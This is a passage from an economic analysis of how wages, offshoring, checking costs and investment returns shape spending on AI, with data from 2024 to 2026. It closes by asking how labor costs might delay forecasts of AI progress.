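The total is 53.4 percent of world GDP, close to the 52.6 percent for 2025 in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The assumption for middle-income countries should therefore be roughly right.

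Halving wages in all low-income and lower-middle-income countries would remove $2.1 trillion, or 3.5 percent of the world total. Developers would lose only 7 percent of the market if they sold nothing in those countries, even though billions of people live there. These figures depend slightly on how countries are classified. In July 2026 the World Bank moved Vietnam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia into the upper-middle group, which raised the 2024 total in the newer *Gross Domestic Product for Upper Middle Income Countries* by about $1 trillion. With that grouping, halving wages would remove about 3.1 percent of the world total.

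Professional pay in rich countries matters more. If managers, professionals and technicians earn half of all pay there, which is a guess, a 20 percent fall in their pay would remove $4.0 trillion, or 6.7 percent of the world total. The two effects would be equal if these workers earned only about a quarter of rich-country pay.

This comparison still overstates low-wage countries' share of the market, because it counts farm work, construction and other manual jobs that a language model can't do. If general AI competes only for professional and office work, and such work accounts for half of pay in rich countries, a quarter in upper-middle-income countries and 15 percent elsewhere, the market shrinks to about $24 trillion. Halving wages in the two poorest groups of countries would then reduce it by 1.3 percent, compared with 16 percent for the 20 percent fall in rich-country professional pay.

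Developers also choose how much to spend on a model as well as whether to train one. Suppose revenue is *V* × *F*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *V* is the size of the market, *F* is spending and *α* measures how much a better-funded model adds. The most profitable budget is

*F* = (*αV*)<sup>1/(1 − *α*)</sup>

If doubling the budget raises revenue by 20 percent (an invented number), *α* is 0.26, and a market 1 percent smaller cuts the best budget by about 1.4 percent. The 3.5 percent loss from low-wage countries would then reduce spending by 4.7 percent, and the 6.7 percent loss from rich-country professionals would reduce it by 9 percent. Cheap labor slows investment in this model, but halving everyone's pay in the two poorest groups of countries changes spending by less than many companies revise their budgets each year.

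### When the customer could hire someone abroad

For work that people can do over the internet, a low wage in India affects what both Indian and American customers would pay a developer, because an American customer can also hire the Indian worker. The cheapest competent worker anywhere therefore sets the highest price a developer can charge for remote work.

Suppose an American firm pays its programmers $60 an hour and could hire equally good ones in India for $25, plus $10 for the extra management and the time difference. It won't pay more than $35 for AI that does an hour of the same work. If the model costs $5 to run, the developer and the firm have $30 of savings to divide, compared with $55 if the firm could hire only in America. If the Indian wage halves, the firm will pay at most $22.50, and the savings drop to $17.50. The developer's revenue from an American customer could fall by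 about 40 percent even though American wages haven't changed.

The ceiling could make low wages abroad matter several times more. Suppose that in the same $24 trillion market, a quarter of rich-country professional pay, or $4.9 trillion, goes to work that firms could send abroad on these terms. At the $35 ceiling, that work is worth $2.9 trillion to a developer, and halving offshore wages lowers its value to $1.9 trillion. Including the lost sales in the low-wage countries themselves, the wage cut shrinks the developer's market by about 6 percent, compared with 1.3 percent when each country is counted separately.

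Unlike the simple wage-bill calculation, this gives some support to Vance's complaint about moving work abroad. Offshore workers compete with AI for American customers, and the cheaper those workers are, the less an American developer can charge for AI.

But firms have been able to hire abroad for decades, and they still employ large numbers of expensive programmers at home, probably because offshore workers are a poor substitute in many jobs. Some jobs require secrecy, a professional license or sitting next to the customer. For jobs like these, the true offshore cost is above $60 and the ceiling doesn't apply. The supply of competent workers at $25 is also limited. If American firms moved a large share of their work to India at once, wages there would rise, and the ceiling would rise with them. An AI developer can meet extra demand by running more copies of a model.

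Competition between developers also limits prices. If rivals have already pushed the price of an hour's work down to $8, lowering the ceiling from $35 to $22.50 doesn't change what anybody charges. The offshore price cap therefore matters most for work that firms already send abroad, such as routine customer service, and only while AI costs nearly as much as the people who do it.

### What companies spend and what they earn

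Most of these effects look small next to what the companies that build the data centers spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that adds Oracle and four Chinese companies and totals $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

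Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Chips take a large part of the rest. Microsoft said about two-thirds of its capital spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. Training takes a still smaller part, because data centers also run models for customers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users.

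Revenue is much lower than spending. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that the company's annual revenue rate had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic said in February that its rate had reached $14 billion. Both figures are probably far out of date, but together they came to about 5 percent of what the four large companies planned to invest in 2026. Those four can spend this much because they earn large profits from advertising, online retail, office software and cloud computing.

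The investment rule gives a rough estimate of how much human work AI would have to replace to justify the bill. If all of the $730 billion is for AI, the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, the companies need about $190 billion a year after running costs. If they capture 20 percent of what customers save, customers must save about $960 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of the world's wage bill. If the companies go on spending $730 billion every year, they will have five years' worth of equipment in use at any time, and the savings must reach 8 percent of the wage bill. A few well-paid occupations in rich countries could provide savings of 1.6 percent, but reaching 8 percent would take many more occupations, and wages in middle-income countries would begin to matter.

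Wages don't explain well why spending took off when it did. Labor's share of world GDP barely moved between 2015 and 2025, from 53.0 to 52.6 percent, according to the UN Statistics Division. The potential gain from replacing human work was about as large relative to the economy in 2015 as it is today, yet nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to pursue it. The larger change was in the technology. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published evidence that language models improve predictably as developers add computing, data and size, which gave companies a reason to expect that a larger budget would buy a better model. In terms of the rule, *r* fell and *h* rose much faster than *w* changed.

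### Why software came first

Wages may explain where the money went even if they don't explain when it arrived. GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $4.0 billion on AI for coding in 2025, more than half of what they spent on AI tools for particular departments. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, about 18 percent of the company's revenue at that month's rate.

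Programmers are well paid, so this looks like the price effect. The table uses rounded 2024 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and its rough wage bill is median pay multiplied by the number of jobs.

| Occupation in the United States | Median pay | Jobs | Rough wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $94,000 | 3.4 million | $320 billion |
| Software developers | $133,000 | 1.7 million | $225 billion |
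| Lawyers | $151,000 | 0.9 million | $130 billion |
| Customer service representatives | $43,000 | 2.8 million | $120 billion |

Software developers rank second in both pay per worker and total wages. Lawyers earn more each, and nurses earn more in total, but much of a nurse's work is physical. Of the three occupations here that work mostly with text, software developers have the highest total wages, which fits the claim that wages steer invention. But an AI developer choosing on wages alone would also have worked hard on law from the start, because lawyers' total wages are more than half those of software developers.

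Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain the order differently in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arguing that the first widely used AI systems were for chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check such output in seconds. Image generators don't fit the wage explanation well, since there are few illustrators and most are not highly paid. Mathematics doesn't fit it well either, since few people earn a living by proving theorems. Yet AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof automatically.

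Code is also well suited to training AI models. Programmers had published enormous amounts of it online. Programs can also be tested automatically, so a developer can have a model attempt a task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. No similar test exists for a legal brief or a business strategy. The people who build AI models are also programmers, so they could use and judge their first products themselves.

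The two explanations fit together if checking counts as part of the model's cost. Suppose a person who earns *w* an hour has to spend a fraction *k* of the original working time checking the model's output, and the computing costs *m*. Then the saving for each hour of work replaced is

*w* × (1 − *k*) − *m*

A programmer on $60 an hour who needs 10 minutes to check an hour's worth of code saves $60 − $10 − $5 = $45. A lawyer on $100 an hour who needs 50 minutes to check an hour's worth of drafting saves $100 − $83 − $5 = $12, and so is a much less valuable customer despite the higher wage. The fraction *k* also changes the effect of a wage cut. A 20 percent cut takes $10 from the saving on the programmer and only about $3 from the saving on the lawyer, so cheaper labor reduces the saving from AI most where checking is easy.

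Recent hiring gives the wage explanation more support. AI companies hire lawyers and other experts to write and grade tasks, which makes hard-to-check work easier to check. The companies have little reason to pay for this in low-paid work that is equally hard to check. So the ease of checking and the supply of data probably decided which products worked first, while pay now influences which difficult work companies spend money on next.

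A test of whether wages steer AI research would need programmers' pay to fall for some outside reason while code stayed as easy to check. If developers then moved researchers from coding to other work, that would show wages had been steering them. AI research has no comparison group like those in San and in Hémous and colleagues, so the evidence that wages steer it is weaker than it is for farm machines.

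### Reasons to invest that don't depend on wages

Some of the money would go into general AI even if human work were much cheaper, most obviously because companies compete with one another. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If a company earns $100 billion a year from products that a better AI model could make obsolete, and thinks that falling behind would add 10 percentage points to its chance of losing them, it makes sense for it to spend up to $10 billion a year to keep up, whatever programmers earn. Competition can also push total spending above what the investment rule would justify for the whole industry, because each company's spending makes the others' positions less safe.

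Governments compete as well. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has put public money into making its own. But governments buy little directly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, together about 0.1 percent of what the large technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Governments probably affect the pace more through export controls, permits and electricity than through what they buy.

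Revenue from consumer products depends on wages only indirectly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that more than 70 percent of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. People who ask for recipes or relationship advice are not replacing an employee, though some consumers do use the product in place of a tutor or a tax adviser. Consumers also pay for subscriptions out of their incomes, so a general fall in wages would reduce consumer revenue by leaving them with less to spend, separately from any effect on demand for automation.

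Returns from scientific discoveries depend less on labor costs. If an AI model helps a company find a drug worth $5 billion, the few million dollars it saves on chemists' salaries hardly matter. As long as such discoveries are a small part of developers' revenue, they can't justify much of the current spending, but they are a large part of what some investors hope for.

All of this weakens the effect of wages. If only half of a developer's expected revenue comes from replacing paid work, the 3.5 percent loss from halving wages in the poorest countries falls to about 1.8 percent.

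Investors' beliefs probably matter more than any of these, because most of the revenue that would justify the spending lies in the future. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years. Raising that estimate to 12 percent increases the expected payoff by a fifth, as much as a 20 percent rise in all office wages would. Opinions about AI can change that much in weeks, while wages take years. These beliefs rest partly on labor costs, since many investors are betting on a share of the world's wage bill, but nobody can estimate that share precisely enough for a few percent to matter.

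The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is a recent example. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, and did not list cheap labor as a reason.

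Spending plans had hardly changed by the end of October. Fitzgerald lists only two changes since July: Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. The worst of the sell-off came after those announcements, so the companies' 2027 plans will be a better test of how much their spending depends on investors' confidence.

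## 2024 to 2026: Where AI is cheaper than people and where it is not

The spending on data centers will pay off only if enough customers find AI cheaper or better than the people they employ now. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early study of computer vision, suggested that many would not. Only 23 percent of the wages American firms paid for visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, went to work that was worth automating at the costs of the time.

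The researchers identified 414 such tasks and asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be to keep it. They estimated what an equally accurate system would cost over five years and compared that with the pay of the workers it would replace in firms of different sizes. The main obstacle was the fixed cost of engineers, about $1.8 million to build a system and $240,000 a year to maintain it, whether it replaced one worker or a hundred.

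Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. That time costs the bakery roughly $14,000 a year. The cheapest system they considered for this task would cost about $720,000 over five years, assuming a small engineering team and free data and computing. Each baker would have to earn more than $500,000 a year for the system to save money.

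Wages had a fairly small effect across the economy too. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a vision system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, which in their model is much like doubling the wage, the share worth automating rose only from 23 to 30 percent. Scale mattered far more, since the share would be 88 percent if one system could do a given task for every firm in the country.

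The 23 percent figure is the share of pay for visual tasks that was worth automating. Those tasks accounted for only 1.6 percent of pay in American businesses outside farming, so the part worth automating was 0.4 percent of all pay in those businesses. The study didn't measure language models. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees* (2026) incorrectly presents the figure as the share of jobs in which AI automation is viable.

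### Why firms often automate part of a task

Several of the same researchers later dropped the assumption that a firm automates either all of a task or none of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate to make a vision system and keep people for the rest of the work. Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. By the paper's estimates, a small system that sorts images into two groups replaces about 80 percent of the labor, and reaching 91 percent takes four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large.

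The table shows the choice for a hypothetical task. Each total is the yearly cost of the system plus pay for the people who do the remaining work.

| Labor the AI replaces | Cost of the system | Total if labor cost $10,000 | Total if labor cost $100,000 | Total if labor cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $210,000 |
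| 95% | $30,000 | $30,500 | $35,000 | $80,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Wages affect how much of a task a firm automates when it has to buy its own system, but this effect can disappear when many firms share one. A firm in a low-wage country with a labor bill of $10,000 keeps its workers, while a firm with the same staff at ten times the pay automates 80 percent of the task. Ten of the high-wage firms sharing one system would automate all of it, and so would a hundred of the low-wage firms sharing one.

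Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. With a separate system for each firm, 8.4 percent of visual work, measured by pay, was worth automating in part and 2.4 percent in full. With one system per task for the whole economy, 95.8 percent was worth automating in full. They conclude that partial automation is often the best choice in the long run, but their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. A general model is closer to a system shared by the whole economy, but the estimate for shared systems leaves out the work of persuading thousands of firms to sign up and adapting the system to each of them, which Svanberg and colleagues expected to be slow.

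### What a finished task costs

Language models are cheap to start using, but somebody has to check what they produce. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge, as a manager would, how well 41 language models did more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. Workers rated 60 percent of the results good enough to use without edits, and 27 percent of them better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to 70 percent in the summer of 2025. Models have improved, so the rate is probably higher now. The study covered only tasks that a language model seemed likely to speed up, so these aren't success rates for work in general.

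A model that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks saves less than 70 percent of the labor, because a person has to check its answers. Suppose a task takes a person 1.5 hours, checking an answer takes 15 minutes, and the person starts again from scratch when the answer is unusable. The model then saves an average of 1.05 hours per task before checking and 0.8 hours after. If it costs $1 per task, it saves money at any wage above $1.25 an hour.

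| Time to check each answer | Hours saved per task | Break-even wage if the model costs $1 per task | Break-even wage if it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.80 | $1.25 | $12.50 |
| 30 minutes | 0.55 | $1.82 | $18.18 |
| 60 minutes | 0.05 | $20.00 | $200.00 |

Cheap labor protects very few jobs from a model that costs $1 per task and whose work is quick to check. It protects many more if the model is expensive to run or its work takes nearly as long to check as to do. This is why Thompson, who worked on all three studies, argues that firms should judge AI by the full cost of each task, including review and correction. Making answers reliably right, rather than usually right, is often the most expensive step.

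### AI bills larger than salaries

In 2026 some people reported that AI cost more than the employees using it. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Axios, *AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). A software engineer in Stockholm said he probably spent more than his salary on Anthropic's model Claude (Landymore, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, 2026). The economist Steve Hanke argues that AI costs more than people do, so firms won't replace most of their workers (TechSpot, *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs*, 2026).

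These cases are unusual. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The 1 percent of firms that used AI most spent $7,500 per employee per month on it, while the median firm spent $11.38. Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026) adds that the top 10 percent spent about $611 and that an American software engineer earns about $16,000 a month. So even the heaviest users spent less than half an engineer's pay per employee. Catanzaro's team also does AI research, which needs a lot of computing for experiments, so its bill is a poor guide to the cost of replacing an office worker.

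Some of the spending was wasteful. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews (Landymore (2026), *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). According to leaked audio from the consulting firm Accenture, people turning PDFs into presentation slides were a big source of token use (Cox (2026), *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*). An analyst at the ratings agency Moody's said, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI" (O'Brien (2026), *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*).

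Firms responded by limiting AI use. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee (Fortune, 2026). Meta and AT&T also introduced caps, and Amazon scrapped its ranking (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Uber's cap still allows $18,000 a year per employee, which is evidence against the idea that AI is a poor buy in general.

An AI bill larger than an engineer's salary can also be worth paying. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year uses $250,000 of AI and gets three times as much done, the cost of the original amount of work falls from $200,000 to $150,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that an engineer on $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens, which pays off if the engineer produces at least 50 percent more. Huang has an interest in higher AI spending because Nvidia sells the chips, but comparing the added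 cost with the added output is the right test. Reports of large AI bills rarely include the number of finished tasks or the time people spent checking them, so they can't show whether the spending paid off at any given firm.

Hanke's argument also depends on the price of AI. Huxiu reports that the price of tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell by 98 percent from late 2022, while firms' total AI bills rose by about 320 percent. The bills grew because firms used far more AI, including agents that take many steps to complete a single request. Landymore suggests that developers are selling tokens below cost to attract customers, so prices may not keep falling.

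Firms may also choose AI when it saves them no money. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labor market with 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs. When AI cost 70 percent of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. The rise was larger, 9.2 points, when AI cost as much as a person, because firms expanded less. These results depend on assumptions that favor AI. For example, AI applies for jobs constantly while people have to search for openings, and wages never change.

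### When the user's time is the limit

For many office workers, a model costs so little that its price hardly affects whether they use it. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who has limited time and attention, and leave money out. Using AI takes some of that time, because the worker has to give instructions and review the results. The tool can help only if

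*χ* × *g* > 1

where *χ* is how much work it does per hour of supervision and *g* is how many hours the worker would need to do one unit of the same work. If a report takes three hours to write and one hour to supervise, the product is 3, so the tool may be worth using. If supervision takes four hours, the product is 0.75 and the worker should ignore the tool even if it is free.

The tool also has to do work that the job needs more of. A consultant who spends most of the day with clients may gain little from software that makes charts, even if it makes them much faster. When the tool is useful but not good enough to take over, the best choice is to use it for part of the day, and this can remain true until the tool improves. Koren and colleagues therefore explain partial automation without the rising cost of accuracy that Li and colleagues rely on.

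This condition does not depend on wages, because the work the tool saves and the work of supervising it take the same person's time. A worker earning $2 an hour and one earning $200 would therefore make the same choice, and cheap labor would have no effect on adoption. The model describes an office worker with a cheap subscription fairly well, but it fits less well where AI use costs thousands of dollars a month or where pay is very low.

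### Differences between countries

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) compares 124 countries by how exposed their work is to automation. For each country, it uses Google's language model Gemini to assess 18,797 tasks from an American list. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a substantial part of it under local conditions, at acceptable quality and cost. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of task-country pairs count as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries.

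Low wages can explain only part of this. China has the highest score although its workers earn much less than Americans. The reasons in Gemini's output refer more often to whether a country has machinery, digital records and connected computer systems. For example, software can check who owns a piece of land if the registry is digital and the rules are clear, but not if the work depends on knowing people in the local office. Of the country features that Garg and colleagues tested, income per person and internet use best predicted the score. They did not include wages or language as separate features, so the results can't isolate the effect of either.

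The Atlas also covers technologies other than AI. In low-income countries, ordinary rule-based software could do more than half of the exposed tasks, and AI is central to only about 35 percent of them, compared with more than 70 percent in high-income countries.

A language model's scores might only reflect a country's reputation, so Garg and colleagues tested whether they could predict firms' use of technology in countries left out of the calculation. In 11 of 12 countries, scores specific to the country gave better predictions than a fixed score for each industry. After removing the effects of income, internet use and region, the Atlas's measure of exposure to AI also accounted for about 22 percent of the remaining differences between countries in the share of ChatGPT use that was for work, and 25 percent for Claude. It was much worse at predicting how much people used these products overall.

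Overall use follows income closely. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a country with 1 percent higher income per person had about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. Singapore's share of Claude use was about 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, and India's was about 0.27 times. But richer countries have better internet connections, more office jobs and more years of schooling as well as higher wages. Singapore also uses English, the language these models have been trained on most.

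Wages can directly affect whether an AI subscription is worth its price. If a subscription costs $20 a month, a worker who earns $5,000 a month has to save about 40 minutes a month to cover it, while one who earns $300 has to save about 11 hours. Free versions reduce this difference but usually limit usage. A cleaner test of the effect of wages would follow firms in one country after a change in the minimum wage, when their internet access, skills and language stay the same. Economists have used this approach to study robots in China.

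AI may also make labor cheaper in poorer countries. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy that imports AI and where about half of workers have informal jobs without legal protection. If AI can easily replace formal workers, cheaper AI reduces demand for them and pushes more people into informal work, but if it makes formal workers more useful, it creates formal jobs. The first outcome would leave informal employers with more cheap labor and less reason to buy machines. The paper cites estimates that AI could affect 26 to 38 percent of the region's jobs, but that only 2 to 5 percent are at risk of full automation.

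### Call centers and programmers in India and the Philippines

Call centers in the Philippines and software firms in India do the kind of work that language models do, at low wages, so they are a good place to check whether cheap labor holds AI back. Suppose a call center worker costs $10 an hour in Manila and $30 in Ohio, including overhead, and each resolves six customer questions an hour. A resolved question then costs $1.67 in Manila and $5 in Ohio. In 2024 the software company Intercom charged less than either, at $0.99 for each question its AI agent resolved. Salesforce charged $2 a conversation, which was cheaper than the worker in Ohio but not the one in Manila. At prices like these, the lower-paid workers limit what an AI company can charge, as they do for other work that firms can send abroad.

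These prices leave out much of what the customer spends. *As AI Costs Rise, Value of "Labor Savings" Erodes* (Ammachchi, 2026) quotes business executives who say firms overlook the costs of preparing data, monitoring, security and continual engineering. Miki Furman, the technology chief of an outsourcing firm with call centers in Latin America and the Caribbean, said that AI has become more expensive for some kinds of work than the people it was meant to replace. Furman's company sells human agents' time, so it has an interest in this claim. However, a call center's AI bill does rise with the number of calls, which makes AI less like a machine whose cost per use falls the more a firm uses it.

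AI can also lower the cost of each task that low-wage workers do. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. In the example above, that would cut the cost of a resolved question in Manila from $1.67 to about $1.45, so an AI agent working alone would have to cost less than that to replace them. The study took place in 2020 and 2021, with an assistant much weaker than current models. Better AI may help experienced human agents more, or replace human agents altogether.

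In India, cheap programmers have not stopped people from using AI to program. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Claude is especially popular with programmers, and India has many of them, so this doesn't show that Indian software firms use AI as heavily as American ones. But it fits the break-even arithmetic, since even a programmer on $12 an hour costs more than the model for work that is quick to check. Indian firms also compete for foreign clients, who can ask for lower prices if AI does some of the work.

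The effect on jobs is less clear. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest software services company, said it would cut about 2 percent of its staff, or roughly 12,000 people. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI productivity gains were the reason. A company has reasons to blame either skills or AI, and weak demand from American clients could also have caused the cuts.

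### After the American immigration restrictions

The US immigration restrictions of 2025 and 2026 could eventually provide a test like the end of the Bracero program, but so far they have produced little usable evidence. Robot installations in American factories rose in 2025, but they rose faster in India and China. In July 2025 Congress also let American firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which makes machines cheaper for every firm, whether or not it lost workers.

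Some policies have also worked against labor scarcity. In October 2025 the Labor Department lowered the minimum wages that farms must pay workers on seasonal H-2A visas, partly because it expected stricter immigration enforcement to leave farms short of workers. These visas have no annual limit, so a farm that loses workers without permits may be able to replace them at a lower legal wage than before, which weakens the reason to buy a harvester. Court challenges to the fee on skilled workers' visas make it hard to say when, or whether, employers began to treat those workers as more expensive.

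A good study would compare industries or counties that relied on immigrants to different degrees, as Clemens and colleagues did for the braceros, and track their orders for machines and software. It would probably reveal more about machines than about general AI, because many of the immigrants the enforcement affects work in farming, construction and meatpacking, and a language model can't pick fruit, lay bricks or cut meat.

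## 2020 to 2026: Labor costs in forecasts of AI progress and risk

Forecasters estimate when AI will be able to do most human work and how fast it will improve after that. Governments and safety researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. Most forecasting models use computing power, or compute, as the main input and leave out wages. If cheap labor slowed investment in AI substantially, the forecast dates would be too early.

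In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and projected when somebody could afford it. Cotra counted better algorithms as extra compute because they get more out of the same chips. Forecasters call the total "effective compute". The median date was 2050, according to the history of forecasting methods in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Wages affected the date only indirectly, because Cotra assumed that spending on training would rise toward a fixed share of national output.

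Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the work of improving AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs and AI that can do all of them. He weighted jobs by economic value, so the percentage AI can do depends on pay. If AI can do programming but not nursing, a raise for nurses lowers that percentage even though AI hasn't changed.

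Davidson's model originally predicted that AI able to do essentially all human work would arrive in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and updating the model's estimates of both moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The group's own model starts from the time horizon, which is the length of coding task AI can complete, measured in the hours a person would need. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The model projects when AI could replace a developer's whole coding staff, when it would match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast it would then improve itself. The inputs include compute and the number of people doing the research, but not what workers elsewhere earn. In December 2025, the new model projected full coding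 automation in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled automated research. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 after unexpectedly fast progress in coding.

One simple forecasting method, extrapolating AI revenue, does have a clear link to wages. The AI Futures Project notes that the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is more than the world's wage bill of about $59 trillion, so the trend could not continue that long unless the economy grew enormously. But at that growth rate, even if all the world's wages were halved, revenue would reach the wage bill only about six months sooner. The group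 gives this method some weight but prefers to forecast AI capabilities directly, because revenue trends often change and it is unclear how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

### Investment, automation and output in GATE

Epoch AI went further in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy in which investment in AI depends on what AI produces. Each year, society divides its output among consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and data centers, and research on better hardware and software. The AI spending adds to effective compute, though building it faster costs more per unit. Some of the compute trains larger models, which can do a larger share of all tasks, and the rest runs them. The number of "digital workers" on a task is

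*N* = compute assigned to the task / compute needed to match one person

Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model in which human and digital workers together produce output, and part of that output pays for more compute. With the default settings, economic growth accelerates over roughly a decade. That result assumes AI can fully replace people in every task.

In GATE, tasks depend on each other, so the ones AI can't yet do limit the economy's total work. Suppose there are two equally important tasks with 50 workers on each, and total work is the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, which is one of the formulas GATE allows. Total work is then 50. If AI takes over the first task with 1,000 digital workers, the new total depends on what happens to the 50 people who used to do it, and Epoch's researchers model only two extreme cases.

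| What happens to the displaced workers | Work done on task 1 | Work done on task 2 | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| They can't do any other task | about 1,000 | 50 | 95 |
| They all move to task 2 at once | 1,000 | 100 | 182 |

In the paper's overview of the first case, displaced workers leave the labor force for good, but in its equations they stay on the task they know. Whether they leave or stay makes almost no difference to the total with 1,000 digital workers beside them.

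In GATE, more labor can raise the return on AI. If 120 people rather than 100 do the second task, total work rises from 182 to 214, and one more digital worker on the first task adds about 39 percent more than before. In Acemoglu's terms, extra digital workers are strongly labor-complementary as long as people move to the work AI can't do. However, plentiful labor on the second task also weakens the incentive to train a larger model that could do it. More labor can therefore either encourage or discourage AI investment in GATE, which was not designed to measure the net effect.

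GATE also has no wages. A planner chooses how much to invest to give a single representative household the best path of consumption. That household receives all pay and profits, so a transfer of $1 trillion from workers to the owners of data centers changes nothing in the model. In reality, workers who lose income buy and save less, and the owners who gain may use the money differently. The single household also leaves out the difference in pay between a programmer in Bangalore and one in San Francisco, which gives their employers very different incentives to buy AI.

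Epoch's researchers list GATE's lack of wages, prices and competition among AI companies as limitations. They also note that incentives in GATE can affect how soon AI takes over tasks but not the order, because it ranks tasks only by how much compute they need. GATE is useful for studying how output can finance more AI, but it can't show whether cheap labor slows that process.

### How long a spending cut would delay AI

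The effect of labor costs on the date can be estimated more simply. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose AI companies' chip budgets fall once by a share *c* and then grow as fast as before. They reach each level of compute later by

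delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(2.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. After a cut of 20 percent, companies buy 80 chips where they would have bought 100, and at this growth rate it takes them about three months to get from 80 to 100.

The first two rows of the table use the spending model from the discussion of the world's wage bill. In that model, the best budget falls by about 1.4 percent when the market shrinks by 1 percent.

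| One-time cut in spending | Delay if progress follows compute | Delay if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% (pay halves in all low-income and lower-middle-income countries) | 19 days | 8 days |
| 9% (professional pay in rich countries falls by 20%) | 38 days | 16 days |
| 20% | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months |

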